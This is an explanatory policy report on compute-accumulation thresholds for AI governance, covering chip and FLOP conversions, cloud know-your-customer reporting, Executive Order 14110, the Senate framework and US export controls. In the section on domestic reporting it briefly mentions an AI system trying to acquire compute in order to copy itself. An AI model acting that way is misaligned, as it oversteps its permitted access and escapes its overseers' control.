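# Early-warning thresholds for the build-up of AI computing power or model access by one actor

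## What is counted, and why a build-up might give warning

An accumulation threshold is a level of computing power, or of access to AI models, at which one actor comes under a new duty even though no harm has occurred. "One actor" means a company, state, person or group under common ownership or control, with all its holdings added together. The actor may have to notify a government, prove its identity, admit inspectors or apply for a licence. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, both for training (the process in which a model learns from data) and for running the finished model. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the chips and the calculating they do. An actor has to gather the chips before it can train or run such a system, so a government that keeps count might learn of a dangerous project early enough to respond.

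A better-known device is the training threshold, which depends on how much compute went into one model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government above 10²⁶. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, a duty that Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish as triggered by "mere possession" of hardware. A firm can easily cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other. For example, a firm that buys 100,000 chips and uses them to rank advertisements never crosses a training threshold, while one that rents the same chips for three months to train a very large model may own almost no hardware when its holdings are counted.

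Some texts count both training operations and hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, restricts training runs by the number of operations they use, and separately defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. The H100 is a data-centre chip now commonly used as a reference for comparing AI hardware.

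### Four quantities

Rules and proposals in this area count four things: the chips an actor holds, the computing speed available to it at one moment, the compute it uses over a period, and its access to finished models. An actor can have a lot of one and almost none of another.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a gap between the computing power a company uses and what it owns. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a median estimate that OpenAI was using hardware equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI owned very little of that hardware. A threshold on chips owned would have missed OpenAI and flagged the companies it rented from, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google, by contrast, owns far more compute than its AI laboratory, Google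 DeepMind, uses.

Computing speed also differs from accumulated use. Speed determines how quickly an actor can train a model and how many copies it can run at once, whether it owns or rents the chips. Accumulated use is the total computation done over time, so even a small cluster can reach a large total if it runs long enough.

An actor can use a trained model with little or no hardware of its own. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A customer who reaches the model over the internet needs none. Developers bill these customers by the token, a fragment of text, and the number of tokens roughly tracks the compute used for each answer. But a token count doesn't show whether anyone else can buy access to the same model, which matters when a small group has a model to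 itself.

### Units and conversions

FLOP counts floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer has done. FLOP/s is the rate at which it can do them. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with an Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s: run flat out for a week, it does 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Real workloads fall short of the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the working formula has four terms:

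compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵. Lockwood derives this in *peak FLOPS*, a set of technical notes, from the chip's design: 528 units for matrix arithmetic, each doing 1,024 operations per clock tick, at 1.83 billion ticks a second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, a cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak does 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. The same cluster would take nearly ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and eight years to reach 10²⁶. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ in about a month.

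Small errors in these conversions matter when someone turns a limit in FLOP into a limit in chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the hardware for a 10²⁶ FLOP run at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak. By the formula, that hardware delivers about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 38,000 chips would be enough for the run. The figure is harmless as an illustration, but a rule that set its limit at 60,000 chips would let through smaller clusters that could do the run.

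Cloud companies usually bill in chip-hours, one chip for one hour, so the 1,000 chips above come to 720,000 chip-hours in the month. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can already estimate each customer's compute from such records, by multiplying the time the customer had each machine by the machine's peak speed and an assumed share of that peak. Data from on-chip counters, power draw and network traffic can sharpen the estimate. The estimate covers only total compute, and it takes further evidence to tell whether the customer used it for one huge training run, many small ones or answering users' questions.

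US export rules measure individual chips by total processing performance, or TPP. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) defines TPP as a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Halving the precision to double the speed therefore leaves TPP unchanged. A chip reaches 4,800 TPP, one of the rule's control levels, with either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

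Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of every chip in a group. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP, a country cap in a US export scheme of early 2025, with roughly 50,000 H100s. By the same conversion, an export-control limit of 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) still uses TPP, allowing case-by-case licensing to China for certain chips below 21,000 TPP if their memory bandwidth is also below a set figure. TPP doesn't account for memory, so two chips with equal scores can differ considerably in how well they run a large model.

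Researchers more often use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. This measure has the same weakness, which Epoch AI lists among the limits of its data.

| Measure | What it describes | 1,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents | hardware held or used | 1,000 |
| FLOP/s | peak speed at one moment | about 10¹⁸ |
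| Aggregate TPP | peak speed, weighted by bit length | about 15.8 million |
| Chip-hours | rental or use over time | 720,000 in 30 days |
| FLOP | work done | about 10²⁴ in 30 days at 40% of peak |

Electric power is a cruder measure of computing power, but outsiders can estimate it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data centres might have to register above 1 megawatt, which it equates with about 1,000 H100s. But each megawatt supports more compute as chips improve, so a limit fixed in megawatts allows more compute every year. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity and Epoch AI's estimates of its hardware imply about 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2023 and about 900 at the end of 2025.

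### Why compute, of all the inputs

AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, so the choice to measure compute needs justifying. Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest justification in February 2024. They argued that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is very concentrated.

Large clusters of chips are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its owner needs a large building, a power connection and permits. Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and that two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. Neither is true of algorithms, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Computing power is also quantifiable, since anyone can count chips and look up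 their specifications, whereas no comparable number exists for talent.

Counting compute can give warning because more compute has tended to produce more capable systems. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute behind notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months since 2010, far faster than chips were getting cheaper. Developers were therefore spending more, and they kept doing so because the returns had been reliable. Public information on who has the hardware can therefore help forecast which actors will matter in a few years. Compute also limits what an actor can do with a model once it has one. Heim and colleagues note that it determines how many copies can run and how fast, which a training threshold does not account for.

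The supply chain has stayed narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates CoWoS, the packaging step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. More companies design AI chips, including Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as well as Nvidia.

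AI chips are easier to count at the packaging plants or memory makers than at the plants that make processor wafers. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. Most of the remaining dies went into phones, PCs and other products, so a count of processor wafers would mostly record those. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, all three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are effectively sold out, which probably leaves little spare supply for a buyer who wants to avoid being counted.

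Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. That survey looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government could do better, but it suggests that chips' owners are easier to identify than their locations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats the case for compute almost point by point, and adds that developers can avoid checks tied to location or shipments by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

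The harder problem is that large holdings are normal. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This leaves few firms to ask, but much of their compute serves cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation. The size of a holding indicates only what an actor could do, so a threshold based on size alone will flag established companies such as Amazon long before it flags a secretive newcomer.

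### Five choices

Anyone who writes an accumulation threshold has to decide what quantity to count, over what period, whom to treat as one actor, where to set the level, and what happens when an actor crosses it.

A rule that counts owned chips mainly reaches cloud companies, while one that counts used compute mainly reaches their customers. The period matters because of structuring, which means splitting purchases or use so that each part stays under the limit. Suppose a customer rents 60,000 H100s from three providers in turn, for 30 days each. At 34% of peak, each provider records about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below 10²⁶, although the whole run exceeds it. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate speed as well as total use, since each of the three would notice a customer with 60,000 chips. If the customer instead rents 20,000 from each provider at the same time,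 only someone who can add the three accounts together will see the whole run.

Adding accounts together requires a definition of the actor. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally, and acknowledges that developers and outside investors own some of the chips jointly. A legal duty would need a stricter definition that specifies whether a subsidiary, a joint venture or a long-term tenant counts towards the total.

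Counting stops being practical if the threshold is set too low. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that 100 high-end gaming cards, which anyone can buy, have the computing power of 33 H100s. At that rate, about 50 cards match 16 H100s, so an inspector enforcing a threshold of 16 H100s would have to worry about hobbyists' hardware. A high threshold avoids this problem, but it becomes less useful if better algorithms let a smaller cluster do the same damage, which is the case Koopmanschap and Barten worry about most.

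Crossing a threshold proves little, so the consequence should probably be mild. Heim and Koessler want training thresholds to work as a first filter that prompts notice and closer study, with decisions on safety measures left to better evidence. The argument seems stronger for accumulation thresholds, because there may not yet be any model to study. A mistaken notice creates some paperwork, whereas wrongly refusing a licence could end a legitimate firm's project.

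People who agree on the arithmetic still make these choices differently. Some would have cloud providers and cluster owners report to their own governments. Export-control officials make licences depend on how much computing power a foreign company can gather. Treaty drafters would have every sizeable holding in the world monitored, with thresholds low enough to include a single rack of servers. Others think chips are the wrong thing to watch and would limit exclusive access, where a small group can use an AI capability and no one else has anything comparable. Some critics consider compute a poor warning sign altogether, because algorithms keep improving and some dangerous models need little of it. Much of this disagreement is about facts: how long before the danger a large holding can be detected, whether anyone can trace it to one actor, and whether the people warned will act.

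## Reporting by cloud providers and owners of large clusters

Under the mildest of these proposals, cloud companies and cluster owners would tell their own government who is gathering large amounts of compute. The government would receive a name, a location and a quantity, and decide later whether to respond. Nobody would lose access to chips just for holding many of them.

### The case for knowing

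A government that wants to follow frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) must rely mostly on what developers disclose. Heim and colleagues worry that these disclosures will become less reliable as developers gain more reasons to obscure them. A cloud provider has an independent record because it must know how many chips each customer used to bill them. Each provider also serves several AI companies, so officials can cover much of the industry through a few firms. Governments already use other businesses this way. Airlines check passengers' identities, and banks verify their customers and report suspicious payments.

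*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued that the United States should adopt such a scheme. At the time, American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy the chips could still use them over the internet. Egan and Heim wanted to close that gap and to give the government more information about domestic companies. Records of the largest users would show officials which developers were at the cutting edge and how the industry works, and might warn of a sudden advance. Officials could also check whether companies were keeping the voluntary safety commitments they had made that year.

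Egan and Heim prefer monitoring cloud customers to banning them. A company can't take back a chip it has exported or control what the buyer does with it, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. A ban on Chinese customers would give up that control, and would probably send them to other suppliers or speed up the growth of China's own chip industry.

The argument for domestic reporting is weakest for the best-known companies. Officials already know that Microsoft and Google have a lot of chips, though they might want more exact figures. They could learn more from reports on actors who attract less attention, such as a well-funded newcomer or a group that rents through a reseller. Egan and Heim even consider an AI system that tries to acquire compute to copy itself, which a provider could stop by requiring every large customer to be a legitimate legal entity.

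### The Egan and Heim scheme

Egan and Heim's central proposal is modeled on know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking, which require a bank to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls it. Cloud providers would have the same duty, but only for customers whose use of AI chips passes a threshold.

The provider starts by converting the chip-hours on the customer's bill into total operations. Egan and Heim suggest setting the first threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Only a handful of models would have crossed it. They cite an estimated training cost of $50 million for GPT-4, which suggests that the companies affected could afford the paperwork. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as algorithms became more efficient or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

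An H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure the US government later used for models, would be roughly 70 million chip-hours. The scheme alerts the provider at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would be 35 million and 56 million chip-hours. If the provider assumed 30% of peak instead, the threshold would rise to about 94 million. A regulator would therefore need to fix the assumed percentage of peak, or two providers could apply the same rule quite differently.

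The warnings should prompt the provider to begin KYC checks before the customer reaches the threshold. The provider asks for proof of incorporation, a tax number, and the names of directors and senior managers. It also identifies the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it, and checks the customer's answers against government registries. The customer must describe in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it. If the checks are incomplete when the customer reaches the threshold, the provider ends the customer's access.

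After a customer passes the checks, the provider keeps watching for changes that don't fit the stated purpose. For example, a customer that said it was running a finished model might show a pattern of use that looks like training. The provider also keeps records of which customers it served and which it refused.

The provider tells the government about a customer only if the customer matches a "high-risk" profile, which the government would define. Egan and Heim suggest several possible signs:

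- the customer appears on a US sanctions or export-control list;
- its owners, directors or internet traffic have strong links to a country of concern;
- the source of its money is unclear;
- it asks for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced current models.

Only the request for unusually large amounts of compute is directly relevant to accumulation by an otherwise respectable actor. An American company with clear ownership and a conventional budget could exceed the threshold and satisfy its provider without ever being reported to the government. The scheme would create a record that officials could request later, which would help them after an incident but wouldn't warn them of one. To learn about every large domestic holding, a government would have to require a report on every customer above the threshold.

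### Why few customers should fall near the line

Egan and Heim expect a "bimodal distribution", in which almost every customer uses either very little compute or a great deal. Frontier training takes orders of magnitude more compute than ordinary AI work and costs tens of millions of dollars, and only a few developers do it. Most customers would therefore pass the threshold from the start or never come close to it. If so, providers would have few borderline cases, and a warning level somewhat below the threshold would flag few customers by mistake.

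They give practical reasons to think providers would know about large customers in advance. AI chips were scarce, so anyone who wanted thousands had to ask ahead of time. Developers also want their chips in one tightly connected cluster, and orders of this size usually go through a sales team. The provider would then know the expected total when it signed the contract, and could check the customer before work began.

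Percentage warnings give less time for larger customers. A customer using 20,000 H100s at 40% of peak performance would take 146 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and the 80% warning would come 29 days before it reached that total. With 100,000 H100s, it would take 29 days and the warning would come six days before, which is hardly enough time to trace the owners of a company that hides them. Providers therefore have to rely on the contract for early warning about customers of that size, and percentage warnings are mainly useful for detecting customers who grow gradually.

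Egan and Heim forecast that customers would fall into two clear groups, but they present no data on customers' use to support this. The forecast seems reasonable for 2023. It would become less reliable if the threshold stayed fixed while chips improved, because more customers would then reach it in ordinary business. Egan and Heim partly expected this, noting that training compute was doubling every six to twelve months. They thought the scheme would cover more developers over time unless someone adjusted the threshold.

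Inference, the running of finished models to answer users, complicates the forecast further. Egan and Heim largely confine their proposal to development and leave inference aside, but chip-hours accumulate whatever the chips are doing. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out, a widely used model can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute for inference than for training. Egan and Heim also give no period after which the count starts again. If it never did, a company that ran a chatbot on 1,000 H100s would cross 10²⁶ after eight years without having trained anything large. A rule would need a fixed window, such as a year, or some way of telling training from other work.

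Even a customer that only trains models will use more compute than its final training run requires. Egan and Heim estimate that experiments and repeated attempts can bring the total to two to four times as much. A customer billed for 10²⁶ operations might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵. Because the provider's count is an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, it will flag some customers who have not crossed the matching training threshold. These false alarms are tolerable if they prompt an inquiry, but much less so if they automatically cut off the customer's access.

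### What a provider can learn about a customer's work

In 2024, Heim, Egan and colleagues examined how much a provider can find out without reading a customer's code or data. They call the measurement of a customer's total use "compute accounting". Providers can base this measurement on what the customer could have done with the hardware or on what the hardware actually did.

| What the provider measures | What it reveals | Do providers already record it? |
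| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips available to the customer | Whether the customer could train a frontier model at all | Yes, for billing |
| Hours of access to those chips | An upper limit on total compute | Yes, for billing |
| Data moving in and out of the cluster | Whether machines elsewhere may be taking part | Yes |
| Power draw | Whether chips are busy or idle, and roughly how busy | Yes |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job | Yes |
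| Counters and memory traffic on the chips | Closer estimates of the operations performed | Some do |
| Code, data and model design | What the customer is actually building | No |

A provider needs only the first two measurements to apply an accumulation threshold, and customers can do very little to falsify them. A customer that rents 50,000 chips can't convince the provider that it rented 5,000. Identity records are much less reliable than these measurements of compute use. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake many of the details providers now collect, and suggest that large accounts may need the kind of investigation banks use for high-risk clients, including commissioned intelligence reports.

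The further measurements help identify the customer's purpose. A large training run in 2024 would probably have used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of data exchange between them and little traffic to the outside internet. A service that answers users is likely to have more outside traffic. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and learned that companies often already collect this kind of information to run their systems efficiently.

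Software can sort workloads from such signals, at least in the laboratory. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier, trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Other researchers have had similar success classifying scientific computing jobs from power draw alone. These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a commercial data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Even with 95% accuracy, the software would misclassify 50 of every 1,000 jobs, which is a lot if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

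Heim and colleagues would combine the software with questions to customers. The provider would list the hardware setups large enough for frontier training, learn what different jobs look like on them, and ask customers with access to such a setup what they intend to do with it. It would then compare the answers with the measurements and investigate any discrepancies. A customer could rearrange its work to disguise the pattern, probably losing some performance, but it could not hide the number of chips.

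A provider currently can't find out exactly which model or dataset a customer is using without looking inside the job, which most providers promise not to do. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually help, by using hardware features that let a customer prove selected facts about a job while keeping the rest secret. This use of confidential computing was still at the research stage when they wrote, but an accumulation threshold doesn't depend on it.

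Reporting by providers assumes that they have no stake in what they report, but some do. Google and Meta run their own data centres for their own AI work, while Microsoft and Amazon have invested in the laboratories they serve. Heim and colleagues insist that a company shouldn't escape a rule by describing its use as internal, and note that a provider and a closely linked developer would both gain from a false report. They suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and perhaps licences for the providers themselves. The problem is serious for domestic reporting because there is often no independent supplier to count the largest holdings.

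Customers might also move to providers in a country that requires less reporting. A government can limit that loss by persuading others to adopt similar rules. For customers based in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the U.S. government. That could ease the privacy dispute, though the United States would depend on its ally to notice problems and report them.

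### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 placed a reporting duty on anyone, whether a company, a person or another organisation, who might "acquire, develop, or possess" a very large computing cluster. They had to tell the government that they had the cluster, where it was and how much computing power it contained. The Commerce Department repeated the quoted wording in its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

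According to Heim and colleagues, the order's initial technical conditions were a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition distinguishes a cluster that can work on one large model from a collection of unconnected computers. About 100,000 H100 chips would meet the capacity condition at their 16-bit peak, and they would draw roughly 100 megawatts. At the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, 50,000 chips would be enough. Such a rule must therefore specify the precision so that owners know whether it applies to them.

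This threshold was high, and Heim and colleagues acknowledged that it would miss some clusters capable of frontier training. In their example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 60,000 H100s. Those chips supply only about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, so their owner would not have had to report the cluster. The developer would still have had to report the model, but the government would have lost the earlier signal from the hardware.

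The order's list of what an owner had to report about a cluster did not include the identity of the customers renting it. This mattered for a company such as OpenAI, which used a great deal of compute but owned very little. If it rented a very large cluster, the owner's report would have shown that the cluster existed and where it was, but not necessarily who was using it.

Cloud providers had a separate duty to identify foreign customers and tell the Commerce Department when one used their services to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Early in 2024 the department proposed rules requiring American providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. The rules would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, not just those with large AI projects. Critics on a presidential advisory committee for telecommunications objected that the rules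 would do little against cyberattacks but would harm privacy and put American providers at a disadvantage.

For domestic projects, the order relied on developers to report their own large training runs and did not require cloud providers to report American customers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic developers so that the government could compare a developer's report with its cloud provider's records. They also noted that the government had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused.

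This split reflected the legal powers available. The reports on clusters and models rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to provide information about the country's capacity to supply its defence. The checks on foreign customers rested on a law about international economic emergencies, which requires the president to declare a national emergency and keep it in force. Neither law was written to supervise AI, and Heim and colleagues thought Congress would probably need to pass a new one.

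### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, before it had a permanent rule, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the kind of powerful models the order covered. The survey could gather details about known developers, but it was a poor way to find unknown ones.

In September 2024 the department proposed replacing the one-off survey with regular reports. Anyone who met the technical conditions for a model or cluster would report every quarter on that quarter's activity and their plans for the next six months. Later reports would need to give only changes. An actor that no longer met the conditions would still have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. The department promised to keep the information confidential.

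The six-month forecast provided most of the early warning. A cluster exactly at 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40% of peak, can complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If owners had reported only on the quarter just ended, someone could have switched on a cluster and finished training a large model before the first report was due. Planning and building a 100-megawatt site takes much longer than a quarter, so an honest owner would have included it in the forecast well before the machines started. Someone hiding a project would have left it out, and Heim and colleagues suggested spot checks and a registry of chip sales to catch such omissions.

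The proposal also changed the networking condition. It kept the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second but applied it to clusters connected at 300 gigabits per second or faster, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Clusters connected at speeds between 100 and 300 gigabits per second would no longer have been covered. The higher networking threshold focuses reporting on hardware better suited to training very large models, but it also gives owners another way to avoid reporting, by using slower connections and accepting less efficient training.

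The department wrote at length about military supply when it explained why it wanted the information. It said it needed to know how many American companies were developing powerful models or had "the computing hardware necessary to develop" them, to judge whether to stimulate the industry. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment and secure against attack, and to prepare for adversaries or non-state groups that might use such models to develop weapons. Much of this follows from the law the department was using, but it leaves some doubt about how officials would have treated a report of a large, unexplained cluster, which they might have read as good news about American capacity.

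*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The cluster rule was still only a proposal. Revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but the power to demand information came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president would already have had a legal basis for restoring the instruction. Egan and Heim trace the identification of foreign cloud customers to a separate order from 2021, in Trump's first term, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify account holders as a defence against cyberattacks.

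The episode provides very little evidence on whether cluster reporting works. The quarterly system never operated, and the survey went to companies the department already knew about, so neither shows whether reports would have revealed an unknown project or how many owners would have failed to file.

### The Senate framework of April 2024

While the order was still in force, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed putting a similar duty into law. Their framework addressed only extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Romney hoped it would "serve as a starting point for discussion", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, and the senators invited comments until 17 May.

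Its two-sentence section on hardware covers more than the executive order did. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would have to report "large acquisitions or usage of such computing resources" to an oversight body. They would also have to know and vet their customers, especially foreign ones (text reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, 2024). The senators suggested the executive order's level as a possible threshold.

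Under the framework, the supplier would have reported instead of the cluster's owner, so an actor could not have escaped notice just by keeping quiet about its own cluster. The duty would also have covered both purchases and rentals, by domestic and foreign customers. These changes would have let the government see a company that owned few chips but rented many, which the order's cluster reports could easily have missed. But the framework did not say how to combine purchases from several suppliers, or over what period to measure whether an acquisition was large, so a buyer could have avoided notice by splitting a large purchase into small orders.

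The senators did not settle who would receive the reports. They considered the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, and a committee drawn from several departments. Developers would also notify the same body before they began training a frontier model, and it would license the finished model before release, so the hardware report would have been the first of several checks on a project.

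Some respondents wanted more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the framework but argued that its training threshold of 10²⁶ operations should fall over time. It cited research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall to an eighth in two years. MIRI was writing about models, but the same arithmetic applies to hardware. If 100,000 H100s were the right threshold in one year, 12,500 would be the equivalent two years later, provided the government still wanted to catch the same abilities. The framework did allow for regular review to keep the threshold appropriate, but it included no commitment to lower it.

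### What current laws count instead

Laws from this period mostly concern models and their developers. The EU AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to improve a model before release, including compute for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and for generating artificial training data. This makes it harder to keep a model below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. The threshold doesn't cover a company that has assembled the hardware but hasn't started training a model.

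California's legislature took a similar approach in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill also would have counted a covered model as a new one if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The state's later law, SB 53 of 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use training compute and revenue.

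Lawmakers had good reasons to prefer this approach. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that training compute corresponds, if imperfectly, to what a model can do, and that developers can estimate it before a run and regulators can verify it afterwards. A regulator can also ask for a model to be tested for dangerous abilities, which isn't possible with a warehouse of chips. Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies the expense of compliance. Revenue is a poor sign of accumulation, because a new laboratory with wealthy backers may hold a very large amount of compute and have almost no sales.

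Reporting rules based on models give governments less warning than rules based on hardware. Suppose a company acquires 100,000 H100s, spends six months installing them and then begins a training run. A duty to report hardware could alert the government during those six months or earlier. A law that applies once training has begun would give about 29 days' warning before the run reached 10²⁶ operations, and a law that applies only after the run passes that threshold would give none.

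European officials collect some information about hardware, though for a different purpose. Heim and colleagues mention a directive that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance. At a rough 1,000 H100s per megawatt, 500 kilowatts would power about 500 chips, about one two-hundredth of the American order's threshold. The reports cover installed power, energy consumption and data traffic. Officials could use them to find large sites, but would still have to ask what chips each site contained and who was using those chips.

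## Export controls on how much compute a foreign company can gather

Unlike a reporting duty, export controls let a government stop chips from being sent abroad. An exporter that needs a licence must tell the US Commerce Department what it wants to ship and who will receive it, then wait for a decision. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The early controls depended mainly on the type of chip and the buyer. Since 2025, US officials have also written rules based on the total compute a foreign country or company can gather.

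### Why officials count the total

The national-security argument is that several thousand H100s in one place can train a capable model or run many copies of it, while a single H100 is of no military interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists what officials fear a hostile government would do with such a model, including developing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Biden White House made a similar case in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which warned that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American, for purposes such as mass surveillance.

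If only large pools of compute are dangerous, small chip orders can go through without a licence. But someone then has to add up each buyer's orders, because a buyer can put the chips from all of them in one building.

Limits on how many chips a rival can gather in one place do much less to stop it from running a model it already has than from training a new one. A rival with 50 separate sites of 100 chips each would struggle to train a frontier model, but it could run a finished one at every site, since a single copy needs only a few dozen chips.

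### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), exporters could send chips to 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, without applying for a licence. The Bureau would normally deny applications for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, fell into what Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calls the "middle tier".

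Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP, which Rhodium Group equated with about 50,000 H100s. Officials would presume in favour of granting licences until a country reached its cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the count began on 1 January 2025, and that a dashboard would show how much of each allocation the bureau had licensed. This would have given officials a running total for each country, but not for each company. One buyer could have taken most of a country's allocation, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed expected importers to race for the quota.

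A middle-tier company that met security conditions could be approved in advance as a "validated end user" and get its own allocation, which did not count against its country's cap. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that this allocation could be more than six times the whole country's. That comes to over 4.7 billion TPP, or about 300,000 H100s.

Cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could apply for a universal version of this status, which let them build data centres in most of the world under a single approval. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. According to the US regulatory text reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, these percentages covered chips owned by the company and all its parents and subsidiaries. Companies also had to give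 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one.

A percentage limit allows more chips as a company grows. A cloud provider with a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in one middle-tier country, more than that country's entire shared allocation, and they would not have counted against it. The bureau evidently trusted American and allied owners enough to allow clusters of this size.

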